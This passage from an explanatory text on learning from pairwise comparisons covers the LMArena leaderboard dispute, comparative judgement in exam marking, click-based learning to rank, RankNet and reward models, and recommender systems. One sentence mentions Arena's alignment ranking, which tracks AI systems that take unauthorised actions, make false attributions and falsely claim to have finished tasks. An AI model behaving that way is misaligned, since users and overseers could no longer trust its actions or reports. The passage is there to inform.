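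LMArena and Singh and colleagues also disagreed about open models' share of the data, mostly because they defined "open" differently. Singh and colleagues reported 8.9 per cent for fully open-source models and another 29.7 per cent for models whose trained parameters are public. LMArena accused them of reporting only 8.8 per cent for open models and said the true figure was 40.9 per cent, which is close to the 38.6 per cent that the two categories add up to.

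The remaining criticisms concern the conditions a Bradley–Terry fit needs. Singh and colleagues found that the Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. Newer models never meet these older ones, and the questions change in the meantime. In one of their simulations, model B beat model D 90 per cent of the time on one kind of task but only 20 per cent on another. Removing D before the second kind became common changed the final order of all the models. In another simulation, limiting which models met each other also produced a wrong ranking. The simulations show that removals can distort a fit, but not that the Arena's votes had split into disconnected groups.

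The choice of pairs was also in dispute. The Arena's researchers had proposed favouring the pairs whose next vote would reduce uncertainty most, but Singh and colleagues saw no evidence that the site did this. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34 per cent of votes, while no model from the small company Reka exceeded 3.3 per cent. LMArena said it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. This is a reasonable aim for a website, but it uses votes on models whose scores may already be well known.

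LMArena said its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and was open to every company. It promised to mark retired models clearly. If a company had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena would also label the released model's score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes arrived after release. Singh and colleagues had asked for more. They wanted LMArena to limit the number of private versions and publish every score.

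By 2026, the leaderboard had become a large business. LMArena (2026) announced in January that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. It sells evaluations to AI companies, and said that OpenAI, Google and xAI use its evaluations to improve their models. Later that year, under the name Arena, it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Arena therefore earns money from companies it ranks, which is a conflict of interest but not evidence that anyone has altered a score.

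Despite the reply, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites the criticism in concluding that such leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find the answers, not how well models do long and consequential work. Singh and colleagues did not measure persuasiveness, so their evidence supports only part of that conclusion. Arena has meanwhile added an alignment ranking, which covers problems that a visitor picking the better of two answers could easily miss: unauthorised actions, false attributions and false claims to have finished a task.

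## Comparing or marking pupils' work

A common argument for collecting comparisons is that people are better at comparing things than at rating them. Much of the evidence comes from schools, where examiners have judged the same work both ways.

### Handwriting judged three ways

Hevner's *An Empirical Study of Three Psychophysical Methods* (1930), supervised by Thurstone, tested three formats for judging handwriting. Her 370 judges, mostly American students, saw the same 20 specimens in each format. They compared all 190 pairs, ranked the specimens, and sorted them, along with 52 others, into eleven piles from best to worst, which amounts to giving each specimen an absolute rating.

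Hevner turned the rankings into comparisons by counting each specimen as preferred to everything below it. She then fitted Thurstone's Case V to both sets of comparisons. The resulting scales agreed closely except in their unit of length. The scale from the piles was spaced differently, and plotting it against either of the others produced a curve. Hevner pointed to an "end effect" that distorted the results at both extremes, because nobody could place a specimen below the bottom pile or above the top one.

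She preferred pairs and rankings for the time being, partly because nobody had devised a way to test the piles for internal consistency. But her experiment doesn't show that people judge more accurately when they compare, because she had no independent measure of the handwriting's quality. The agreement between pairs and rankings is unsurprising, since ranking is a way of comparing.

### From essays to a scale

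In 2004, the assessment researcher Alastair Pollitt proposed replacing exam marking with comparisons, a method now called comparative judgement. British exam boards had been using the method since the 1990s to check that their standards matched.

Pollitt's proposal addresses the problem that some examiners mark more generously than others. If one gives every essay three marks more than another would, a pupil's result depends on who reads the work. When a judge compares two essays instead, the judge's generosity applies equally to both and cancels out. The judge also doesn't need a detailed mark scheme, only an idea of what makes one essay better than another.

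A computer shows each judge a series of pairs of essays, and a Bradley–Terry fit turns the choices into a score for each essay. Few essays are compared more than about 20 times, so some win every comparison, and the ordinary fit would give these an infinite score. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (Hamilton and Tawn, 2024) describes the usual remedy, which is used by No More Marking, the largest platform. With the software's default setting, 20 wins out of 20 count as 19.7, and no wins count as 0.3.

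The simplest way to choose pairs is at random, but this produces many comparisons between a very good essay and a very bad one, where the answer is obvious. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information from a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the first essay wins. An even match gives 0.25, and a match that the favourite wins 95 per cent of the time gives about 0.05. Pollitt therefore argued for adaptive pairing, a form of query selection in which the program pairs essays that seem close in quality.

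Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, tried the method on 564 essays about river flooding from a geography exam set by the English exam board AQA and usually taken at 17. The program paired essays at random in the first round, then paired those with equal numbers of wins in the next two, as in a Swiss chess tournament. From the fourth round, it paired essays with close fitted scores. In 15 days, 23 teachers and examiners made 3,519 judgements, 2.2 per cent of the possible pairs. The reported reliability was 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. When two examiners had marked a similar question in the ordinary way, their marks correlated at 0.59.

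Whitehouse and Pollitt also estimated that 60 judges could judge that year's roughly 23,000 essays in nearly 15 hours each. At the typical speed of 133 seconds per judgement, that time allows only about one judgement per essay. Their study used more than six per essay, and at that rate each judge would need nearly 90 hours to assess the essays for a single question.

### What the reliability figure measures

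The 0.97 is a scale separation reliability, or SSR. It estimates how much of the variation in the fitted scores reflects real differences between essays:

SSR = (variance of the scores − average squared error) ÷ variance of the scores

In the geography study, the scores had a standard deviation of 4.96 and a typical error of 0.81. Squaring these gives a variance of 24.6 and a squared error of 0.66. Subtracting the squared error from the variance leaves 23.9, so the SSR is 23.9 ÷ 24.6, or 0.97. The errors come from the fitted model, so the SSR is only as accurate as the model's error estimates.

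Split-halves reliability avoids this dependence. A researcher divides the judges at random into two groups, fits a separate scale to each group's answers, and correlates the two scales. Averaging the correlations over many random divisions directly measures whether different judges would produce the same scores. Each scale uses only half the judgements, so the uncorrected average tends to understate the reliability of the full scale.

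Neither figure is comparable to the 0.59 for marking, which measures agreement between two individual examiners. The SSR measures the reliability of a scale that pools about a dozen comparisons per essay. Averaging a dozen marks would also produce a far more reliable score than a single mark.

### How adaptive pairing inflates reliability

Adaptive pairing can also exaggerate differences in quality between essays. If all the essays are equally good and the judges toss coins, half the essays have a win after one round. The program then pairs winners with winners, and half of these win again by luck. After four rounds, about one essay in sixteen has four wins and about one in sixteen has none.

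Random pairing would produce the same numbers of wins, but a lucky essay would mostly have beaten ordinary opponents. With adaptive pairing, it has beaten essays that were themselves winning, so its Bradley–Terry score is higher. Unlucky essays lose to others that have also been losing, so their scores fall further. Essays from the two groups are rarely compared with each other, so few results show that an essay at the top would beat one at the bottom only half the time.

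The scores therefore spread out, although the essays do not differ. The error estimate does not account for earlier luck having determined the later pairs. If luck doubles the spread of the scores while the estimated error stays the same, an SSR of 0.5 becomes 0.875 without any new information about the essays.

Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment showed the effect by simulation. *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) reports that adaptive pairing can give an SSR above 0.8 on random data, whose true reliability is zero.

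Bramley and Sylvia Vitello then compared the two designs on 150 real essays from GCSE English, an exam taken at 16. Benton and Gallacher reanalysed the results in 2018 in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* One group of examiners judged adaptive pairs and another judged random pairs, each making about 14 comparisons per essay. The adaptive design had an SSR of 0.97 and the random design 0.72. When Bramley and Vitello used a full set of comparisons among some of the essays to measure how much the scale had been stretched, the adaptive figure fell to 0.84. This is still above 0.72, so adaptive pairing may have brought some real gain. But the adaptive scores predicted pupils' results in other English assessments slightly less well than the random scores did, which is hard to reconcile with a large gain.

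The scores from the geography comparisons correlated at only 0.63 with the marks the essays had received. Two measures of the same quality can correlate no higher than the square root of the product of their reliabilities, which is 0.76 here, given 0.97 for the comparisons and 0.59 for the marks. The judges may have valued something missing from the mark scheme, since several of them mentioned the strength of an essay's argument, and the word "argument" isn't in the scheme. However, if the true reliability of the comparisons were about 0.67 rather than 0.97, that would by itself explain the low correlation.

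The developers accepted the criticism. Kimbell (2022), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, reports that investigations such as Bramley's traced the problem to the adaptive component, and that the software company running the system then modified the algorithm to solve it. RM Compare now assures customers in *Tackling Reliability in Adaptive Comparative Judgement* that its results are reliable, though it is describing a product it sells. According to Hamilton and Tawn, the platform Digital Assess made its pairing less adaptive, and No More Marking stopped investigating an adaptive scheme of its own.

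Hamilton and Tawn regard this retreat as a waste, because close pairs provide more information per judgement. They would rather correct the scores. In simulations with 100 items and 20 rounds, they found that the usual adjustment for unbeaten essays did little to reduce the bias under Swiss pairing, probably because it depends on an essay's share of wins. Close matches push that share towards a half, which leaves almost nothing to adjust. A different adjustment, which adds a small fraction of a win in each direction to every possible pair, worked much better. They also propose a bootstrap correction, which estimates the bias from simulated assessments and removed most of it in their tests.

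### How many comparisons are enough?

Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, collected 101 datasets from several disciplines. They conclude that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. For 100 essays, that means 500 judgements, because each judgement compares two essays. They also find that the SSR can be used in place of a measure of agreement between judges, but they recommend requiring an SSR of at least 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7.

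*On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) recommends 41 comparisons per item, or 2,050 judgements for 100 essays. The two recommendations differ partly because they have different aims. The higher figure comes from simulations of how many comparisons are needed to estimate the spread of the scores accurately, and according to the paper it depends on the number of items and how much they differ. A school that only wants a dependable ranking can probably manage with fewer. The paper also warns that the SSR can be too high when judges disagree about what they are looking for, a problem that choosing different pairs will not fix.

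### Do people really compare better than they mark?

In comparative judgement, many people judge each essay instead of one person marking it, and a statistical model combines their answers. Benton and Gallacher wanted to know whether the comparing itself made any difference. They used the same 150 GCSE essays as Bramley and Vitello, each of which 17 other examiners had also marked out of 40.

They used these marks to create what they call pseudo-comparisons. They took each pair of essays that a judge had compared in the random-pairs study and looked up the marks that one of the 17 examiners had given those essays. The essay with the higher mark won, and a coin toss settled ties. They then fitted a scale to these results as if the examiner had compared the essays side by side.

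They judged each set of scores by how well it predicted the pupils' results in English Language coursework and in English Literature as a whole. The adjusted marks in the table correct for each examiner's leniency and for how widely they spread their marks.

| Method | Examiner minutes per essay | Correlation with coursework | Correlation with Literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | 7 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
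| One mark, adjusted | 7 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Two marks, averaged | 14 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Two marks, adjusted | 14 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Comparisons, adaptive pairs | 25 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Comparisons, random pairs | 23.5 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Pseudo-comparisons from marks | 94 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| All 17 marks, averaged | 119 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

Real comparisons predicted the other results better than a single mark did, but no better than pseudo-comparisons. Benton and Gallacher conclude that the benefit comes from the number of judgements and the way the model combines them, not from placing two essays next to each other. Two adjusted marks did at least as well as the comparisons and took much less time.

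These correlations come from fewer than 130 pupils, so each has a typical error of about 0.06, and the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance. The marking times are also rough, because examiners estimated them in a questionnaire, giving a combined time for two questions. The people who compared the essays, unlike the 17 markers, had experience of marking this exam paper, which should have favoured the comparisons.

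The table also suggests that comparisons discard useful information. The pseudo-comparisons used about 13 marks per essay but predicted no better than two adjusted marks, while averaging all 17 marks predicted much better. Since 13 marks is not far short of 17, most of the loss probably comes from recording only which essay won and not by how much.

Examiners got through essays about four times as fast by comparing them as by marking them, because each comparison took three and a half minutes and covered two essays. The advantage of comparisons may therefore be that they make it practical to collect many opinions, even if each opinion is no better than a mark.

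In *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics*, Jones reanalysed published studies using raw scores from the comparisons instead of a fitted model. The raw scores were less reliable and less valid in only about a fifth of cases. This result is compatible with Benton and Gallacher's emphasis on the model, because the statistics do a different job for marks than for comparisons. Marks need an adjustment for lenient examiners, whereas comparisons remove leniency without one. If the pairs are also random, most essays face opponents of similar average quality, so counting wins is nearly as good as fitting scores.

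### Ofqual's test on history essays

England's exam regulator, Ofqual, ran a test that separates one person's judgement from the benefits of pooling several people's. In *Marking reliability studies 2017*, Holmes, Black and Morin took 60 answers to each of three history questions. For each question, 12 to 15 examiners ranked the answers by quality, using a few agreed examples as reference points. They also compared pairs of answers online. In a parallel exercise, examiners marked the answers in the usual way, and some of them also did the ranking and comparing.

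Comparing essays directly did not make individual examiners noticeably more consistent than marking them. An examiner's ranking correlated on average at 0.59 with that of the principal examiner, who sets the standard for the paper. The correlation for marking was 0.57, and the difference was well within chance. Examiners agreed with one another about equally when ranking (0.52) and marking (0.53). Most of the examiners who ranked the essays were new to the paper, which may have lowered their correlations.

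The paired comparisons had an SSR of 0.87 or 0.88, with 23 to 27 comparisons per answer. Again, this describes a pooled scale, so it isn't directly comparable with the agreement of 0.53 between individual markers. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average from the agreement between individuals. Six to eight examiners marked each question, and for that many markers the formula gives a reliability of 0.87 to 0.90. Pooling their marks should therefore have been about as reliable as the comparisons.

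The Ofqual researchers were more optimistic than Benton and Gallacher about how long comparison takes. They suggested that a smaller set of comparisons could predict as well as the other methods without taking longer. Schools Week's *New method of exams marking could transform teachers workload* reports that they also found paired comparison could match double marking in significantly less time. The two studies' results may differ because of the subject, the length of the answers or the number of comparisons, so neither settles which format is more efficient in general.

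### Reliable judgements of the wrong thing

Judges can agree and still reward the wrong qualities. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs, 2022) examines two claims from the literature: that people are better at comparing than rating, and that comparisons are valid because they pool experts' views.

Supporters usually base the claim about human ability on Thurstone and the psychologist Donald Laming, who wrote that all judgements are comparisons. Kelly and colleagues point out that Laming also thought comparisons were "little better than ordinal", meaning that people can say which of two things is greater but not reliably by how much. Laming used his research to argue for exam questions with objectively correct answers. Thurstone's evidence came from items that people can take in almost at once, such as handwriting or short statements. A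 judge with two long essays has to remember the first while reading the second, and may end up comparing each with an internal standard, as a marker does.

They object that the claim about validity depends on who counts as an expert. In a study of chemistry experiments by McMahon and Jones, pupils gave more weight to factual recall and teachers to scientific explanation. Both groups produced reliable scales (0.89 for the pupils and 0.87 for the teachers), so high reliability can't show whose view of quality is right. Researchers also sometimes remove judges who disagree with the rest, which is hard to justify if the method's authority comes from combining different expert opinions. In addition, a pupil who appeals a grade can't be told which qualities of the essay raised or lowered it, only which other essays were judged better.

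Jones and Inglis (2023), in *The validity of comparative judgement*, reply that they never considered the method valid by definition. They agree that assuming so would be a poor basis for reforming exams, and they cite their group's own studies as evidence that the scores often measure what they should. In mathematics tasks that required written explanations, secondary pupils' scores were related to their numeracy but not their writing ability. Primary pupils' scores were related to both, so good writers may have gained an unfair advantage. When people who had not studied mathematics since age 16 judged mathematical work, their judgements were unreliable and correlated only modestly with those of mathematicians.

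This evidence counters the criticism that researchers take validity for granted, and it makes the concern about non-experts less serious for advanced mathematics. The problem remains in the chemistry study, where both groups knew enough to judge consistently but wanted different things. The evidence also doesn't help a pupil who wants an explanation.

Benton and Gallacher checked for a bias towards longer essays. Very short essays scored poorly under every method, but very long ones had no advantage over those of average length. The judges who compared essays were no more likely to favour length than the principal examiner. These judges were experienced examiners, so the result may not hold for people without training.

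### When to compare and when to rate

Comparisons are most useful when there is no good way to correct for differences between judges. In Benton and Gallacher's data, all 17 examiners had marked all 150 essays, so it was easy to see who was lenient. If each examiner had marked only five, a high average could have meant a lenient examiner or five good essays. A comparison avoids this problem because the same person judges both items. Comparisons also help when quality is hard to describe in a mark scheme, or when most items would be rated near the same end of a scale.

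Ratings are better than comparisons when the same people judge many items or when the size of a difference matters. They are also better for deciding whether a piece of work is good enough, because comparisons alone cannot set a pass mark.

The same considerations apply to judgements of AI systems, though people may not judge chatbots or robots the way trained examiners judge essays. Christiano and colleagues ran their own test of comparisons against numerical scores in 2017. For datasets that turn grades into pairs, such as those Lambert describes, it matters who gave the grades. Benton and Gallacher's pseudo-comparisons worked as well as real ones, but both marks in each pair came from the same examiner. If the two grades come from different people, the pair may show only that one grader is more generous. When people say how strongly they prefer an answer, keeping only the winner may lose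 useful information, as it seems to have done with the essays.

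## Search engines that learned to rank from clicks

A Bradley–Terry fit gives scores only to items that have been compared, such as chess players or essays. A search engine could not work this way, because it constantly receives new queries and has to order pages that nobody has compared for those queries. It needs a formula that computes a score from features of the page and the query, such as how many words they share. Learning to rank is the task of finding such a formula from examples.

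### From items to features

Herbrich, Graepel and Obermayer (1999), in *Support Vector Learning for Ordinal Regression*, studied how to predict grades that have an order but no fixed spacing, such as "irrelevant", "partially relevant" and "relevant". They gave each document a latent score, U(x) = w·x, where x is a list of the document's features and w is a list of weights. If document 1 has a higher grade than document 2, its score should also be higher, which means that

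w·(x₁ − x₂) > 0

Finding the weights therefore means classifying the differences between documents as positive or negative. Herbrich and colleagues used a support vector machine, a standard classification method that penalises any pair it doesn't put in the right order by a clear margin.

The weights apply to features rather than to particular documents, so the method can score a document that nobody has graded. The test used 107 medical documents retrieved for a single question about hormone replacement therapy, with the words in each document as its features. After training on 6 to 24 of the documents, the method ordered the rest better than a classifier that treated the three grades as unrelated categories. Because the test covered only one question, it is weak evidence of how well the method works in general.

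Herbrich and colleagues made their pairs from grades, so they could also estimate where on the scale one grade ends and the next begins, which comparisons alone cannot show.

### A click as a comparison

Grading documents is slow, and search engine users rarely volunteer feedback. In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002), Joachims used their clicks instead.

Joachims treated a click as a comparison in which the user prefers the clicked link to every link above it that they skipped. A click does not show that a page is good. Joachims cites records from an older search engine that used three ranking methods of clearly different quality, yet the average position of the clicked links was about sixth for all three. People seem to click the most promising links among those they look at, even if better ones are further down.

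In his example, someone searches for "support vector machine", gets ten links and clicks the first, third and seventh. The click on link 3 shows a preference for it over link 2, and the click on link 7 shows a preference for it over links 2, 4, 5 and 6. The click on link 1 produces no comparison because there was no link above it to skip. Links 8 to 10 produce none because the user may never have seen them. The page yields five comparisons without asking the user any questions.

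Joachims fitted the weights with a ranking support vector machine, which minimises

½‖w‖² + C × (sum of the shortfalls)

The shortfall for a pair is the amount by which the clicked page's lead falls below 1. If the clicked page leads by 0.5, the shortfall is 0.5, and if it trails by 0.5, the shortfall is 1.5. If it leads by 1 or more, the shortfall is 0. The first term keeps the weights small, and C sets how much the shortfalls count relative to that term. The method allows for some wrong clicks, but it has no link function, so a lead of 0.5 doesn't correspond to a particular probability of being preferred.

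To test the method, Joachims built a search engine called Striver, which pooled the results of Google and four other engines and reordered them. About 20 researchers and students at the University of Dortmund used it in late 2001, and he trained the ranking on 260 of their queries. He then blended the learned ranking with a rival ranking into a single list, so that users saw almost the same number of top links from each without knowing which ranking a link came from. Against Google, users clicked more of the learned ranking's links on 29 queries and more of Google's on 13. The other 46 queries were ties or had no clicks. The learned ranking also beat MSNSearch by 18 to 4 and a simple merger of the five engines' results by 21 to 9.

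Striver's learned ranking relied on Google's results, and a place in Google's top ten had the second-largest weight of any feature. The experiment therefore does not show that 260 queries were enough to build a better search engine than Google. But Striver did learn from clicks to combine the engines' results in a way that suited this group. For example, it favoured pages from CiteSeer, a site for scientific papers.

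The click rule only produces comparisons that favor a lower link over a higher one, so reversing every results page would satisfy all of them. For each clicked page, Joachims added 50 artificial comparisons that ranked it above pages picked at random from the pool, partly to keep the learned ranking close to the original.

### Where people look before they click

The rule assumes that people read a results page from top to bottom. Joachims, Granka and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (2007) by tracking the eyes of Cornell students as they used Google to answer ten questions. They obtained usable recordings from 29 students in the first phase and 16 in the second. In the second phase, some students unknowingly saw the top two results swapped or all the results on the page in reverse order. Separate judges ranked the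 results by how promising their summaries looked.

Students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked the first far more. On swapped pages where the judges preferred the first result, students clicked the first but not the second 15 times, and the second but not the first once. Where the judges preferred the second, those counts were 10 and 7. Joachims and colleagues attributed this to trust in Google's ordering. The surrounding results also affected clicks, since students who saw reversed pages clicked links that the judges ranked lower on average.

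The click rule avoids some of this bias, because a student who trusts Google and clicks the top result produces no comparison. In the first phase, the rule's comparisons agreed with the judges 80.8 per cent of the time, while the judges agreed with one another 89.5 per cent of the time. Swapping or reversing the results did not significantly change the rule's accuracy. When judges assessed the pages instead of the summaries, the rule agreed with them 78.2 per cent of the time, and they agreed with one another 86.4 per cent.

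Joachims and colleagues also tested other rules. Counting only the last click on each results page was slightly more accurate, at 83.1 per cent in the first phase. Preferring later clicks to earlier ones was no more accurate than chance in the second phase. Preferring a clicked link to the unclicked one just below it was 84.1 per cent accurate in the first phase. But someone who blindly clicked the first result every time would score 62.4 per cent on this rule, because Google's order is usually right.

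The assumption that users read results from top to bottom is only roughly true. Students had looked at the second result before 83 per cent of their clicks on the third, but before only 55 per cent of their clicks on the sixth. The eye-tracker missed some glances, so the true figures are probably higher. Still, in the "support vector machine" example, the preference for link 3 over link 2 is probably more reliable than the one for link 7 over link 2.

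### RankNet and the reward-model loss

*Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent* (Burges, Shaked and colleagues, 2005) introduced RankNet, a neural network that scores documents for Microsoft's search engine. It takes the features of one document for one query and produces a score, o. During training, the network scores two documents, i and j, and the logistic curve turns the difference in their scores, oᵢ − oⱼ, into a probability P that i should rank higher.

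Training minimises a quantity called the loss, which here is the cross-entropy between P and a target probability T:

loss = −T ln P − (1 − T) ln(1 − P)

T is 1 if document i should rank higher, 0 if document j should, and ½ if they are tied. When T is 1, the second term disappears, leaving

loss = −ln P = ln(1 + e^−(oᵢ − oⱼ))

The loss is 0.31 if document i leads by one unit, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 3.05 if i trails by three units. For badly misordered pairs, the loss grows roughly linearly, so a few wrong labels do less damage than they would with a squared error.

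As in Elo's update, each training step moves the two scores in proportion to how surprising the result was. But it does so by changing the weights of a shared network, which also changes the scores of other documents.

A reward model for a chatbot usually learns by maximum likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model, which means minimising −ln P over the comparisons. Let r(x, y) be the score for answer y to question x, with y₁ the preferred answer and y₂ the other. The two methods then correspond as follows:

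| Part | RankNet | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Context | A search query | A question, x |
| Items compared | Two documents for that query | Two answers to that question |
| Score | oᵢ, from a neural network | r(x, y), from a neural network |
| Link function | Logistic | Logistic |
| Target | 1, 0, or ½ for a tie | 1 for the preferred answer |
| Loss for a clear preference | ln(1 + e^−(oᵢ − oⱼ)) | ln(1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))) |

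For a clear preference, the two losses are identical. Both depend only on differences between scores for the same query or question, so neither gives a reason to trust comparisons of scores across different queries or questions.

Anyone who fits a neural network to the Bradley–Terry model by maximum likelihood will arrive at the same formula, so the match does not show that reward models came from RankNet. Burges and colleagues cite Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper but call its assumptions too restrictive, because no set of strengths can make one item certain to beat another. RankNet's logistic curve has the same limit.

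RankNet learned from grades, not clicks. People had graded some of the documents for 17,004 queries from 1 to 5, and Burges and colleagues turned the grades into about 3.5 million training pairs. Each document had 569 features, many of them counts. To measure success, they used NDCG, which gives a document of grade g at position k a credit of

(2^g − 1) / log(1 + k)

and divides the total for the first 15 positions by the best possible total. A grade of 5 is worth 31 times as much as a grade of 1 in the same position, and a perfect ordering scores 1.

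On 2,834 test queries, RankNet scored 0.488 with a hidden layer of ten units and 0.477 without a hidden layer. The best earlier method tested scored 0.460, and each figure has a margin of about 0.01. The hidden layer's advantage was not statistically significant, and adding the layer increased training time from just over one hour to almost six. Much of RankNet's improvement therefore seems to come from its loss function rather than the extra flexibility of a neural network. All the scores look low partly because only about 1 per cent of the test documents had grades, and the rest add nothing to the score even if they are relevant.

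RankNet was also the first of three generations of ranking algorithms in Microsoft's web search, which later moved to ensembles of decision trees, according to the company's retrospective, *RankNet*.

### Duelling bandits

RankNet learned from a fixed collection of judgements. A live search engine can also choose which rankings to compare, but users have to put up with any bad ones it tries. This is a version of the bandit problem, named after a gambler who wants to find the best of several slot machines while losing as little as possible. The gambler sees how much each machine pays, whereas a search engine can only blend two rankings, as Joachims did, and record which one gets more clicks. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, by Yue, Broder and colleagues, gives the example of a company that installs a search engine with several built-in ranking methods and has to find out which suits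 its documents.

They use regret to measure what is lost by showing worse methods during learning. Each method shown adds to the regret the probability that the best method would beat it, minus one half. If the best method would beat A 60 per cent of the time and B 70 per cent of the time, comparing A with B adds 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. Regret stops growing once the search engine shows only the best method.

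Their algorithm picks one method as the provisional champion and compares it with each of the others in turn. It drops a rival once the results show with enough confidence that the rival is worse. If a rival proves better, it becomes the new champion. Closer contests need more comparisons, about four times as many when the better method wins 55 per cent of the time as when it wins 60 per cent. The expected regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and Yue and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The proof requires that the methods have a consistent order, without cycles. The Bradley–Terry model and Thurstone's model with equal spreads both meet its conditions.

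In *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, Yue and Joachims (2009) consider ranking methods defined by a list of weights, so there are infinitely many to choose from. Their algorithm changes the current weights in a random direction and compares the two resulting rankings. If the new weights win, the current weights move a small step in that direction, and otherwise they stay the same. Yue and Joachims assume that each set of weights has a hidden value and that a link function turns the difference between two values into the probability that one set beats the other. But the algorithm never estimates these values, so it improves a policy from comparisons without a reward model.

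Yue and Joachims tested it only on simulated users. Ten million comparisons on data from Microsoft raised NDCG to about 0.596, close to the 0.612 of a ranking support vector machine that learned directly from the graded documents. Real users would probably be harder to learn from, because the simulated users all had the same tastes and chose between rankings just as the theory assumes, with a logistic link function.

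### A policy with only one step

Together, these systems had most of the six ingredients. RankNet computed a latent score from features and had an explicit noise model, but it learned from a fixed set of grades. The duelling-bandit algorithms chose their own comparisons and collected new ones as they ran, but they did not fit a score to predict the answers.

The largest gap is in the policy, which in RankNet only sorts documents by their scores. An error in the score can put a poor page at the top, but sorting cannot produce a new page designed to exploit the error. Joachims did worry about people manipulating the rankings, and did not know how far one user could distort them by repeatedly clicking the same links.

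Sorting also treats each query separately, but people often search in several steps. In the second phase of the eye-tracking study, students made an average of 2.2 queries per question. When they rephrased a query, the top result was usually better than before, which suggests that they learned from the earlier results how to word the next query. Joachims and colleagues used such sequences to get more comparisons. If someone searches for "oed", clicks nothing, then searches for "oxford english dictionary" and clicks a link, that link is probably a good answer to the first query too. The judges preferred such links to the top two results of the earlier search about 84 per cent of the time. But none of these methods would show a result because it might lead to a better query next time. That requires a policy that accounts for later steps, which is the problem reinforcement learning addresses.

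## Recommender systems trained on what users do

A search engine has a query to work from, but a shop or video site that makes unprompted suggestions has to rely on what people bought, clicked or watched before. Few visitors rate anything, but websites record their behaviour automatically, so recommender systems learn mostly from this behaviour, known as implicit feedback.

### Choices as comparisons

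Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012) point out in *BPR* that such records contain only positive evidence. A customer who hasn't bought a kettle may dislike it, may never have seen it, or may buy it next week. The usual approach was to label every purchase 1 and everything else 0, then train a model to predict the labels. But the items labelled 0 include everything the shop might recommend next, so a model that fit the labels perfectly would score all of these items at 0 and could not rank them.

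Their method, Bayesian personalised ranking, dates from 2009. It assumes only that a user prefers each item they chose to each item they did not, and it draws no conclusion about two chosen items or two unchosen ones. If x_ui is the score of item i for user u, the usual logistic curve turns the difference x_ui − x_uj into the probability that u prefers a chosen item i to an unchosen item j. Training minimises

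Σ ln(1 + e^−(x_ui − x_uj)) + λ‖Θ‖²

where the sum runs over all combinations of a user, a chosen item and an unchosen item. Θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, and λ sets how strongly the second term keeps them small. The first term is RankNet's loss with a user in place of the query. Rendle and colleagues cite the RankNet paper and say that it learns one ranking for everybody, whereas theirs differs from user to user.

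In one version, the model gives each user and each item a short list of numbers. To score an item for a user, it multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results. For a viewer with the numbers (2, −1), a film with (1, 0) scores 2 and a film with (1, 1) scores 1, so the model predicts a 73 per cent chance that she prefers the first. Training finds whatever values fit the choices, so nobody decides what the numbers mean. The system can score a film for a viewer who has never come across it, but a new film has no useful numbers until somebody watches it. The method therefore falls between a chess rating, which needs games, and RankNet, which could score a new page from its words.

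Rendle and colleagues tested the method on 565,738 film ratings by 10,000 Netflix users, using only which films each user had rated and not the number of stars. They hid one of each user's rated films and measured how often a method scored it above films the user had never rated. No single ranking for all users could have scored above about 88 per cent on this measure, and even simple personalised methods did much better. Their method needed only eight numbers for each user and each film to match an established method that used 128.

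The test measures how well a model predicts users' behaviour, which is also what it was trained on. If a user would have loved a film they had never heard of, the test still counts it as a mistake to rank that film above the hidden one.

### YouTube's changes of target

YouTube has changed the main target of its recommendations more than once. Cristos Goodrow, who had worked on the system for over a decade, explains why in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021). At first, the homepage showed everyone the most popular videos. YouTube began building a recommendation system in 2008, and for several years the system relied mainly on clicks.

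To show what went wrong, Goodrow describes a tennis fan looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match. The fan clicks a video whose title and thumbnail promise footage, but finds someone in a bedroom talking about the match. The same thing happens with the next video. A system that relies on clicks counts both as successes. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compares recommending videos this way to suggesting a television programme because many people landed on it while changing channels. From March 2012, YouTube made time watched the main signal.

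YouTube reported that views immediately fell by 20 per cent and, in another post, that total viewing time rose. In the second post, YouTube also said it wanted videos that would lengthen the whole viewing session, including whatever the person watched afterwards. It took longer viewing as a sign of happier viewers and noted that more viewing would bring in more revenue. Some creators had started shortening their videos so that more viewers would reach the end, and others had lengthened theirs to accumulate minutes, but YouTube told both groups that this would not work.

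Watch time solved much of the problem with misleading titles but didn't show how much viewers valued what they watched. Colyer (2016), in *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations*, quotes YouTube's engineers as saying that they "rarely observe the ground truth of user satisfaction". One of them, McFadden, told Arab News that after watching a particularly good speech he realised that nothing in the data showed how much he had liked it. Goodrow mentions staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language, hours that would count in the videos' favour.

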